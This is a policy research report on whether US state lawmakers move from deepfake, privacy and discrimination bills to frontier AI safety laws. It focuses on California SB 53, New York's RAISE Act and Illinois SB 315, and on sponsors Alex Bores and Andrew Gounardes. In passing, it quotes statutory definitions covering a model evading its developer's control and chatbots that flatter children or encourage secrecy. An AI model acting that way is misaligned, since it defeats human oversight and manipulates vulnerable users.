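# Do lawmakers who start with deepfake, privacy and discrimination bills go on to sponsor frontier AI safety bills?

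## Two kinds of AI bill and the lawmakers who sponsor them

In the United States, most new law on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from state legislatures. Most of their AI bills concern harms people already suffer, such as fake sexual images, misuse of personal data, biased hiring software and chatbots that manipulate children. A much smaller group concerns a disaster that has not happened, in which one of the most capable AI models kills many people or helps someone do so. Some lawmakers have led bills of both kinds. Their work on existing harms might prepare them for the disaster bills, narrow how they see those bills, or have little effect on whether they sponsor them. Few researchers have studied the question directly, so any answer has to draw on scattered evidence from sponsors' records, experiments on legislators, surveys and the texts of the bills.

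### Present-harm bills and frontier bills

A present-harm bill targets damage that AI already causes. For example, on October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or partner. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, the law defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and bans them for users under 18. A chatbot may not pose as a real person with feelings, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy. If it does, the state attorney general can sue the developer.

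A frontier bill places safety, reporting or audit duties on the developers of frontier models because of catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then run many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers go by the computing power used in training, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 is the standard example. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, according to an official analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

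The definition of catastrophic risk does most of the work in separating the two kinds. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
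- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers would probably fall outside this definition because each case would be a separate incident, but New York's companion law would apply from the first case.

The two kinds of bill overlap much more in their legal tools than in the harms they address. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risk to children and undergo an independent audit, as Boston 25 News also reports. Frontier bills often require audits too, but this is still a present-harm law. Two other California laws, covered in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, are harder to classify.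 SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. Their sponsors spoke of critical infrastructure and increasingly powerful systems, which sounds like frontier language, but the laws cover AI systems in general, so they are not frontier bills in the sense used here.

Bills aimed at present harms can also be broad and controversial. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated decision systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

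### What a sponsor does

In this report, a bill's sponsor is the lawmaker who introduces it and leads it through a chamber. In California, that lawmaker is called the "author", and a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs the bill. For example, the committee analysis of SB 53 names Senator Scott Wiener as author and lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors.

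A sponsor starts with a text, which may come from an advocacy group or another state's statute. The sponsor files the bill, asks for a hearing, presents it in committee and answers its opponents. Someone also has to find a colleague to lead it in the other chamber, count votes, decide which amendments to accept to get it passed, and finally deal with the governor's office. This work takes time and favours that the lawmaker could have used on another subject.

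SB 53 shows how much bargaining this can involve. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader SB 1047 the year before, and business groups opposed the new bill or demanded changes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030 and its whistleblower protection for contractors. Its revenue threshold for large developers also rose from $100 million to $500 million, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

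Bargaining over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act continued after Hochul signed it in December 2025. She complained in a memorandum that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed changes with the legislature. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, introduced the amending bill, S 8828, on January 8, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the bill defined large developers by revenue and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

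Utah Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew his AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Co-sponsors only add their names in support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois legislature finished passing SB 315 on May 29, 2026, and that Senator Cristina Castro joined as a co-sponsor on May 30. Adding her name after passage doesn't show whether she cares about the subject.

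Votes are even weaker evidence. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). SB 53 first passed the California Senate 37 to 0, and the Senate later accepted the amended text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. When nearly everyone votes yes, the roll call can't distinguish lawmakers who worked on the bill from those who only voted for it.

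That argument for treating sponsorship as the better sign of commitment rests on how legislatures work rather than on a measured result. A lawmaker may carry a bill because an advocacy group asked, and the effort shows willingness more than understanding. The effort required also varies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both supported the Illinois bill, which must have made it easier to carry.

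Filing dates can also be an unreliable guide to which kind of AI bill a lawmaker took up first. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* dates the introduction of SB 315 to January 24, 2025, but at that point the bill made only technical changes to a predatory lending law. A Senate floor amendment later replaced the entire text with the AI provisions, as Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* explains. The Senate passed that version on May 21, 2026.

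### How many bills of each kind

The number of state AI bills has grown very fast. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives counts from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). NCSL estimated that lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023. In 2025 it tracked 589, in all 50 states. For 2026 the article has only an early estimate, from other sources, of at least 240 new bills by February 1, in addition to many held over from 2025.

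The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, reported a higher count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants a single national standard, and a high count helps its case. But most of the difference is probably due to scope, because the NCSL figure excludes bills that do not concern the private sector.

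Frontier bills are a small part of any of these totals. Early in 2026 Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 bills in 30 states that centred on chatbots alone. They name six states with new bills on catastrophic risk: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. That list may be incomplete, because they also include frontier models among the subjects under consideration in at least a dozen states. The bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah are combined bills, with both frontier and child-protection duties. Frontier laws are a similarly small share of those enacted. The April 2026 update to the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new or revised laws under headings such as education, health insurance, algorithmic pricing and automated decisions, but its frontier heading has only one entry, New York's amendment.

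If most AI bills are present-harm bills, then most lawmakers with any record on AI will have sponsored one, whatever they do next. A frontier sponsor's earlier deepfake bill is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other. A fair test would also include the much larger group of lawmakers who sponsored present-harm bills and never took up frontier risk.

### The three frontier laws

As of October 22, 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier laws in place. The terms below come mainly from the committee analysis of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

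| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Sponsors | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Sen. Andrew Gounardes (D); Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (D); Rep. Daniel Didech (D) |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
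| Main duties | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection; yearly disclosure statement; yearly independent audit |
| Threshold of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
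| Effective | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Some published summaries give different figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold of 100 people and a $100 million test for computing costs in New York's law, but neither is in the amended text. Dougherty says the whole Illinois law takes effect in 2028 and puts its damage threshold at $1 million. The Act's text gives 2027 and $1 billion, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also gives 2027.

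All three laws work in much the same way. A large developer writes and publishes a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles incidents. Before releasing a new model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments. The state does not tell the company what counts as safe enough, but can fine it for failing to publish, making misleading statements about the risks, or breaking its own framework. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

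Illinois adds an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer to check whether the developer has complied. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out to Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework fully, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky.

The frontier AI safety laws mostly require disclosure, and a lawmaker can support disclosure while doubting that a catastrophe is likely. Leading one of these laws is good evidence that a lawmaker took frontier risk seriously enough to work on it, but weaker evidence of any settled view about how large the risk is.

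Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law, so every lawmaker who has sponsored an enacted frontier law is a state legislator. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan released an outline of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

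### Three possible answers

Working on a deepfake or privacy bill may make a lawmaker readier to take on frontier risk, because they learn how the technology and its makers operate and meet the experts. It may instead lead a lawmaker who first encountered AI as a consumer problem to keep treating every later AI bill as consumer protection. Or both kinds of sponsorship may have a common cause, such as technical training, a persuasive advocacy group or a run of alarming news, in which case the lawmaker would have sponsored the frontier bill without the earlier one.

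## The view that early AI bills prepare lawmakers for frontier risk

In the best case, a lawmaker's first AI bill is training for a frontier bill. A state senator with no background in computing might agree to carry a bill against political deepfakes. Before the first hearing, she has to decide what counts as a fake, and whether the duty should fall on the person who posts a video or on the company whose software made it. She will probably get some of this wrong, and a lobbyist will point out the mistakes. If an advocacy group brings her a draft frontier bill a year later, she will have some idea of what to ask, while a colleague who has never worked on AI may decline to take it on.

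### What a first bill can leave behind

The most obvious benefit of working on an early AI bill is learning the vocabulary. A lawmaker who sponsors a deepfake bill learns to distinguish the developer of an AI model from the people who use it, and she needs that distinction to make sense of a frontier bill. This prepares her only partly, because frontier bills also depend on ideas such as training compute that she has had no reason to learn. Her staff learn too, and in an office with only a few aides, the one who wrote the definitions may contribute more to the next bill than anything the lawmaker herself remembers.

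Keith Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) explains why a legislature should value this knowledge. Legislators often vote without knowing exactly what a bill will do, so the chamber gains if some members become experts and share what they learn. In return, Krehbiel argued, the chamber gives specialists influence through committee seats and favourable rules of debate. He tested the theory on the US House of Representatives, partly by comparing the voting records of committee members with those of the whole House. Committee members were mostly not extreme, which counts against the view that committees mainly serve special interests.

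That supports the learning view only indirectly, since Krehbiel did not follow members from one subject to the next. Part of his theory is also evidence against the view. He expected chambers to favour members who can specialise with little effort because of earlier work or strong interest, which describes a computer scientist better than a senator who learned about AI by working on a deepfake bill.

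Negotiating a bill also gives its sponsor contacts. The academic who testified about deepfakes can refer her to experts on biological weapons, and people at the large AI companies already know her. She has heard the companies' usual objections and has some sense of which ones an amendment can fix.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a reason to think these assets carry over from one subject to another. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy, conducted in Washington between 1976 and 1979. He concluded that a proposal has its best chance when a recognised problem, a workable idea and a favourable political moment coincide. Somebody usually has to bring the three together, and he called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time and reputation into an idea, often for years before the moment comes.

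Kingdon also described "spillover", in which success on one subject makes success on a similar subject more likely. Politicians want to repeat what worked, the coalition behind the first law can regroup, and advocates can point to a precedent. For example, Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railways in 1980. Similarly, a state that has passed a deepfake law might find it easier to pass a frontier AI law. But Kingdon was describing whole fields of policy, and spillover could happen even if a different lawmaker led each bill.

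In *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997), Michael Mintrom tested statistically whether policy entrepreneurs affect legislation. He studied school choice, which lets parents choose among schools, in the American states between 1987 and 1992. Legislatures were more likely to consider and approve it where policy entrepreneurs were promoting it. These entrepreneurs were already working on school choice, so the study can't show what would lead one of them to take up another issue.

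Reputation may matter as much as knowledge. A lawmaker who has sponsored one AI law is an obvious person for an advocacy group to approach with its next proposal. She is also a natural candidate for a technology committee, where she could help decide which AI bills get a hearing. In *Legislative Entrepreneurship in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2000), Gregory Wawro studied whether House members benefit from gathering knowledge, drafting bills and building coalitions. He found that members who put more effort into this work gained little in votes or campaign money, but those in the majority party were more likely to rise to leadership posts.

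So the theory makes it plausible that lawmakers learn from early AI bills, but it is not a test of that view. If the view is right, sponsors of frontier AI safety bills should have worked on present harms first, and they should have used something identifiable from that work, such as a contact or an answer to an objection. New York's RAISE Act is a useful case because its two sponsors came to the bill in different ways.

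### Alex Bores's bills in order

Alex Bores, a Democrat from Manhattan, joined the State Assembly in January 2023, three years after finishing a master's degree at Georgia Tech, according to Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores*. He studied computer science with a focus on machine learning. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, that he had also worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, including at an AI start-up that used early transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

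His first major AI law concerned deepfakes. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker wants to watermark authentic content* credits him with leading passage of New York's election-deepfake law in 2024. By the end of that year, he was planning four bills on content provenance, which is data attached to a picture or video that records its source and any edits. He had also begun a frontier AI bill.

| Date | Step |
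|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Computer science degree and technology career |
| January 2023 | Joins the Assembly |
| 2024 | Leads passage of the election-deepfake law |
| August 2024 | Writes a first draft of RAISE and sends it to the major developers |
| December 2024 | Produces a second draft; is also planning the provenance bills |
| Early 2025 | Files A768, on discrimination by automated decision systems |
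| March 2025 | Introduces RAISE and a provenance bill on the same day |
| June 2025 | The legislature passes RAISE |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs it, with changes to follow |
| 2026 | Files a bill on AI companions and children |

The dates of the drafts come from Bores's interview with Tech Brew. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* confirms that he is the prime sponsor of A768, the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act". The list has no dates, but the Assembly numbers bills roughly in the order they are introduced, so A768 came well before RAISE (A6453). MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reports that RAISE and the provenance bill, A6540, were introduced on the same Wednesday.

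Bores wrote the first version of RAISE before he filed A768 or any of the provenance bills. Only the election-deepfake law clearly came earlier, probably by a matter of months, since New York's legislature normally finishes its session in June. The filing dates alone therefore give the misleading impression that he moved steadily from deepfakes to discrimination to catastrophic risk.

Bores also kept working on both kinds of bill. When Tech Brew asked why he had focused on catastrophic harm, he answered that RAISE was "just handling part" of what AI policy had to do, and mentioned his bills on deepfakes and data transparency. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* reports that his platform for Congress combined children's safety, a national privacy law, deepfake penalties and independent testing of powerful models.

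When Tech Brew asked Bores about his degree, he said it meant that he "wasn't intimidated in diving into the issues". He also said he had seen from inside the industry what incentives companies face. Since the question was about his degree, his not mentioning the deepfake law is only weak evidence that the law didn't prepare him. But he plainly knew a good deal about machine learning before he filed any AI bill, which limits how much a first bill could have taught him.

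Bores seems to be the kind of specialist Krehbiel describes, one a chamber relies on because he already has the knowledge. He said that members bring different backgrounds and that because his is in technology, "I do a little more on these issues than others".

### Where the RAISE Act came from

RAISE's most direct model was another state's frontier bill, California's SB 1047. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes RAISE as inspired by it. As introduced, RAISE combined the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost above $100 million, as the final version of SB 1047 had. The first draft of RAISE dates from August 2024, the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Bores did not start it in response to the veto.

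What he did with the later drafts is the clearest example of learning from industry objections. By early 2025 he had studied the fight in California and told Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* that some of the criticism was "in good faith". The draft kept SB 1047's safety plans and outside audits. It dropped several other things:

- a new state board to update the rules for frontier models;
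- a publicly owned computing cluster;
- the requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down completely, which critics said would hurt open-source developers, who can't switch off a copy that someone else holds.

Under the learning view, a sponsor should have this kind of knowledge. But Bores got it from Scott Wiener's experience with SB 1047, another state's frontier bill, and not, as far as his account shows, from his own deepfake law.

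He then negotiated with the companies directly. By his account, the major developers sent back edits on the August draft, the December draft and the version published in March 2025, and he amended the bill in May and again in June. He may have had some of these contacts already. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported C2PA, the provenance standard he was promoting, and MultiState names all three among the developers that RAISE would cover. It is reasonable to guess that working with these companies on labelling images made it easier to send them a safety bill. But nothing Bores told either outlet confirms this, and a lawmaker drafting a bill about five or so companies could have contacted them without that earlier work.

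Working on the provenance bills may even have misled lawmakers about how companies would respond to a frontier bill. "I don't think anyone opposes this," he told Pluribus News about content provenance, because the industry was already adopting the C2PA standard. A lawmaker who had dealt with AI companies only over C2PA would have learned to expect a friendly argument about details, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, a frontier bill.

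Drafting early AI bills and drafting frontier bills take some of the same skills. MultiState notes that most state AI bills regulate the use of a tool and the organisations that deploy it, whereas RAISE regulates the model and its developer. Drafting a discrimination bill such as A768 is therefore fairly poor practice for drafting a frontier bill. The provenance bill is closer to RAISE because it puts a duty on the companies that provide the image generators. Bores answered questions on RAISE in the Assembly for about 90 minutes, which takes a command of the subject. He could have acquired that from his degree, his earlier bills or ten months of negotiating RAISE.

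When Bores explains why he took up frontier risk, he mostly talks about the risk itself. He told PoliticsNY (2025) that AI companies themselves had warned that their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the federal government was not acting. In the memorandum he filed with the bill, quoted by MultiState, he said the bill was meant to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". He began his talk *Frontier Model Safety* by saying that he and his wife were expecting their first child, and by describing how different that child's world would be from his own.

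He also has a longer-standing interest in biological risk. The Assembly's list includes A3283, a bill on companies that make synthetic genes and the equipment for producing them. It has a lower number than RAISE, so it came earlier in the same session. A lawmaker worried about engineered diseases could take up frontier AI for that reason, without first working on deepfakes.

Bores comes closest to the view that early bills prepare lawmakers for frontier risk when he argues from history. In a co-signed op-ed urging Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, Bores (2025) argued that government had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media, and that ordinary people had suffered as a result. He made a similar point to Tech Brew about Congress trying to add rules for social media 10 to 20 years after the fact. A lawmaker could well learn this from working on existing harms, but also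 from reading the news, and Bores doesn't say where he learned it.

Outside groups also had some part in the bill. A speaker from Encode, an advocacy group that also backed California's SB 53, described Wiener, Bores and Gounardes to 80,000 Hours as "our determined sponsors". The phrase suggests a close working relationship, but it doesn't show who wrote which parts of the bill. Bores says he "did a first draft" himself.

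### Andrew Gounardes

Andrew Gounardes, who led RAISE in the State Senate, is in one respect a better test of the learning view than Bores. He is a lawyer without a comparable technical career, so he is more likely to have learned what he knew about technology companies while in office. He also had a substantial record before RAISE. In June 2024 Hochul signed two laws he had sponsored. The SAFE for Kids Act restricts the algorithmic feeds that social media companies may show to users under 18 without a parent's consent. The New York Child Data Protection Act limits what data companies may collect about those users and how they may use it.

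Neither law is about AI in the usual sense, although the feeds depend on recommendation algorithms. Working on them gave Gounardes practice in regulating large technology companies, some of which lobbied against him. The order also fits the view, because the children's laws came first and the Senate version of RAISE followed in March 2025.

Bores seems to have had the text before Gounardes joined. He had been circulating drafts since the previous August, and he introduced his bill in the Assembly about three weeks before the Senate bill, which is dated March 27. If Bores did have the text first, the children's laws may have mattered more for the reputation they gave Gounardes than for what they taught him. An Assembly member with a difficult technology bill needs a senator to carry it, and Gounardes, who had just passed two laws over the industry's objections, would have been an obvious person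 to ask. This is an inference from the dates, but it is the strongest sign in either sponsor's career that earlier work led to the next proposal.

His public case for the bill drew on both subjects. In the press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) opened by asking whether a parent would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The background section covered AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and society losing control of AI. It cited the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of expert advisers, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

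The seatbelt comparison could have come from a campaign for children's online safety, but the evidence about catastrophe came from elsewhere. Gounardes seems to have kept his way of talking to the public about technology and added different facts. This is roughly what one would expect if earlier work helps more with the politics of a frontier bill than with its substance. The press release is also consistent with the view that he never stopped seeing AI as a children's issue.

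### What sponsorship cost Bores

A lawmaker who knows enough to lead a frontier bill may also know that doing so is risky. Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a safely Democratic Manhattan district and made AI central to his campaign. In November 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that he would be its first target. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate.) It is funded by AI investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to election filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him.

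The advertising against Bores did not have to mention AI safety. Axios reports that one $1 million advertisement attacked him for working at the data company Palantir and called him a hypocrite for now wanting limits on AI. Bores has said he left over Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about 39% to 35%. It is hard to infer voters' views of RAISE from the result. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Lasher was the favourite from the start, with support from the retiring congressman and from Hochul, his former boss, and at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for Bores, including more than $13 million from a group with indirect funding from Anthropic. Their total was over twice what Leading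 the Future spent against him.

Bores also gained ground while the attacks were running. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks had brought him national press coverage, and most of his allies' money arrived towards the end, so the effects are very difficult to separate. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* also concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt him.

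Bores's loss may matter less than its effect on other politicians. Transformer's reading is that Leading the Future wanted to show other candidates that opposing Silicon Valley was unwise. Before the vote, Bores also described the race as a signal to every other politician, in an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026). A state legislator who had passed a deepfake law and was considering a frontier bill would have good reason to pay attention. Her experience with AI bills wouldn't necessarily make her bolder if she had also learned how much the industry can spend.

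When Transformer published its article, however, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. The group had not opposed Gounardes, who sponsored the same act. Bores evidently drew $8 million in attacks because he was running for Congress on the act, not just because he had sponsored it in the state legislature.

### Whether the expertise stays in Albany

Bores gave up his Assembly seat to run, and his term ends on January 1, 2027. City & State's *Vanessa Aronson is running for Assembly* (2025) reported in September that one candidate had already filed for the seat in case he left it. RAISE remains law, but the Assembly will soon be without Bores and whatever he knows about defending or amending it.

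In Krehbiel's theory, the whole legislature benefits from a member's expertise, but that works only while the expert is there or has passed the knowledge on. David Siffert, a candidate for another Manhattan seat, thought Albany was about to lose nearly all of its expertise in AI. "Only one state legislator has a deep understanding of AI and technology policy," Siffert wrote in *Responses to DID Candidate Survey*, and that legislator was leaving at the end of the year. Siffert gave no name, but the description fits Bores. The claim is rather unfair to Gounardes, and Siffert was running to be "Albany's tech expert" (Siffert 2026, *2026 Primary Candidate Questionnaire*). Still, if a legislature depends this heavily on one member, a lost congressional race can undo much of what it has learned.

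Siffert won the Democratic primary by 15 votes, and as of July no Republican was running, according to Straus News' *David Siffert Wins Assembly District 66 Dem Primary By 15 Votes*. In their campaign pitch, Siffert claimed to have taken on the technology industry "to pass legislation to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm". That sounds like RAISE, though Siffert did not describe their role. They had been legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil-liberties group, and had spent four years on technology policy. Their campaign answers list discrimination and privacy violations alongside biological weapons and attacks on the banking system. Siffert, the most likely person to replace Bores as the Assembly's AI specialist, therefore moved between present harms and catastrophic risk as an advocate, before sponsoring any bills.

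## The view that early AI bills tie lawmakers to consumer harms

A lawmaker who has passed a deepfake law might be less open to a frontier bill than a colleague who has never worked on AI, because she already has a particular kind of harm in mind. For example, a girl's classmates have used an app to make a fake nude picture of her, a company profits from the app, and the attorney general can sue the company. A bill about engineered viruses has no identifiable victim like this girl. If the lawmaker judges every later AI bill by how well it would have helped the girl, she will usually rate a frontier bill poorly.

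### How a first bill could fix a framing

Identifiable victims probably do the most to keep lawmakers focused on consumer harms. In *Helping a Victim or Helping THE Victim* (2003), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein asked people to give money towards a house for a poor family. People gave more when told that the charity had already chosen the family than when told it would choose later. The people a frontier bill would protect are like the family not yet chosen. Legislators routinely think about large groups, so the effect may be smaller on them than on donors.

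Victims also make it easier to say who is responsible. Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people start to see a hardship as a problem for government when they can blame it on human action rather than fate. A deepfake can be blamed on the person who made it, but the sponsor of a frontier bill has to persuade colleagues to assign blame for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

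The committee that hears the first AI bill also affects how lawmakers see later ones. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called the way people understand an issue its "policy image" and the bodies with authority over the issue "venues". They argued that image and venue support each other. While most Americans saw nuclear power as cheap energy and progress, a small group of officials and members of Congress who favoured it kept control. Once opponents drew attention to accidents and waste, other committees, regulators and courts became involved, and the image got worse still. Similarly, if AI bills go to a consumer-protection committee, its members will mostly hear about consumers, and the next AI bill will seem to belong there.

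Committees hold on to subjects they already control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after the Democrats won the House in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. But a committee that handles consumer protection can still take up bills on catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes consumer-protection law. In California, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee analysed SB 53.

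Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, builds on Baumgartner and Jones to explain how the framing of an issue changes who seems to have a stake in it or relevant expertise. He examined 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 417 used an innovation frame, 413 an ethics frame and 187 an international competition frame. He did not study AI safety as a separate frame, and he notes that it became popular only later. A member who started on AI in those years would therefore have heard a lot about growth and bias and probably much less about catastrophe. However, Schiff did not find that public messages about the ethics of AI led Congress to pay more attention to it, which is some evidence against the idea that constituents' complaints set a lawmaker's framing.

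A first bill also brings a lawmaker allies among the civil-rights and consumer groups that helped pass it. These groups will return with amendments, and they may be disappointed if the sponsor spends the next session on catastrophic risks. But they do not always see a frontier bill as competing with their priorities. Accountable Tech (2024), an advocacy group best known for its campaigns about social media, praised California's SB 1047 as a landmark bill with "crucial guardrails".

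Finally, a sponsor has to keep working on a law after it passes. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains that early choices in politics are hard to reverse because people invest in them and each further step makes it more difficult to change course. Colorado's discrimination law needed two years of defence and then a replacement. Anyone who had led it would have had little time for a second large AI bill, whatever their views on frontier risk.

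### Three lawmakers who might look anchored

Anchoring could describe three different kinds of lawmaker. One never considers catastrophic risk because nobody on her committee or among her allies brings it up. Another has heard the argument but thinks deepfakes and discrimination matter more. A third accepts that a catastrophe is possible but has no staff time left after her consumer bill.

All three lawmakers would be missing from a list of frontier sponsors, but advocates would have to approach each one differently. A briefing might be enough for the lawmaker who has never considered the risk. The one who ranks it below other issues would want better evidence, or a reason to act without it. A finished draft and a colleague to share the work would probably help the lawmaker who is short of time more than another argument would.

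A lawmaker who ranks catastrophic risk lower is anchored only if her first AI bill caused that ranking, meaning she would have judged the evidence differently had she started with a different bill. She may instead have compared the evidence for the two dangers and chosen the one that is already hurting people.

### The House letters against SB 1047

The clearest example of lawmakers ranking present harms above catastrophe comes from Congress. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led a group of California Democrats who opposed SB 1047, the broader frontier bill. California's legislature was close to passing the bill, which Newsom later vetoed.

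| Date in 2024 | Who wrote | To whom | Existing harms they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Lofgren | Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor | Misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts, workforce displacement |
| August 15 | Eight House members | Governor Newsom | Misinformation, disinformation, nonconsensual deepfakes |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Anna Eshoo | Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas | Scams, nonconsensual pornography |

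Early coverage of the August 15 letter, such as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, named only Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) adds the other four, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Signing a joint letter takes little effort, like co-sponsoring a bill, so the letters are better evidence about Lofgren and Eshoo, who wrote at length, and Khanna, who issued his own statement, than about the other signers.

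In her letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren described SB 1047 as "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. She saw "ample evidence" for discrimination and misinformation, and pointed out that people were already suffering from both. In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) objected that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of demonstrable misuse, and asked for a more targeted approach to "real-world harm".

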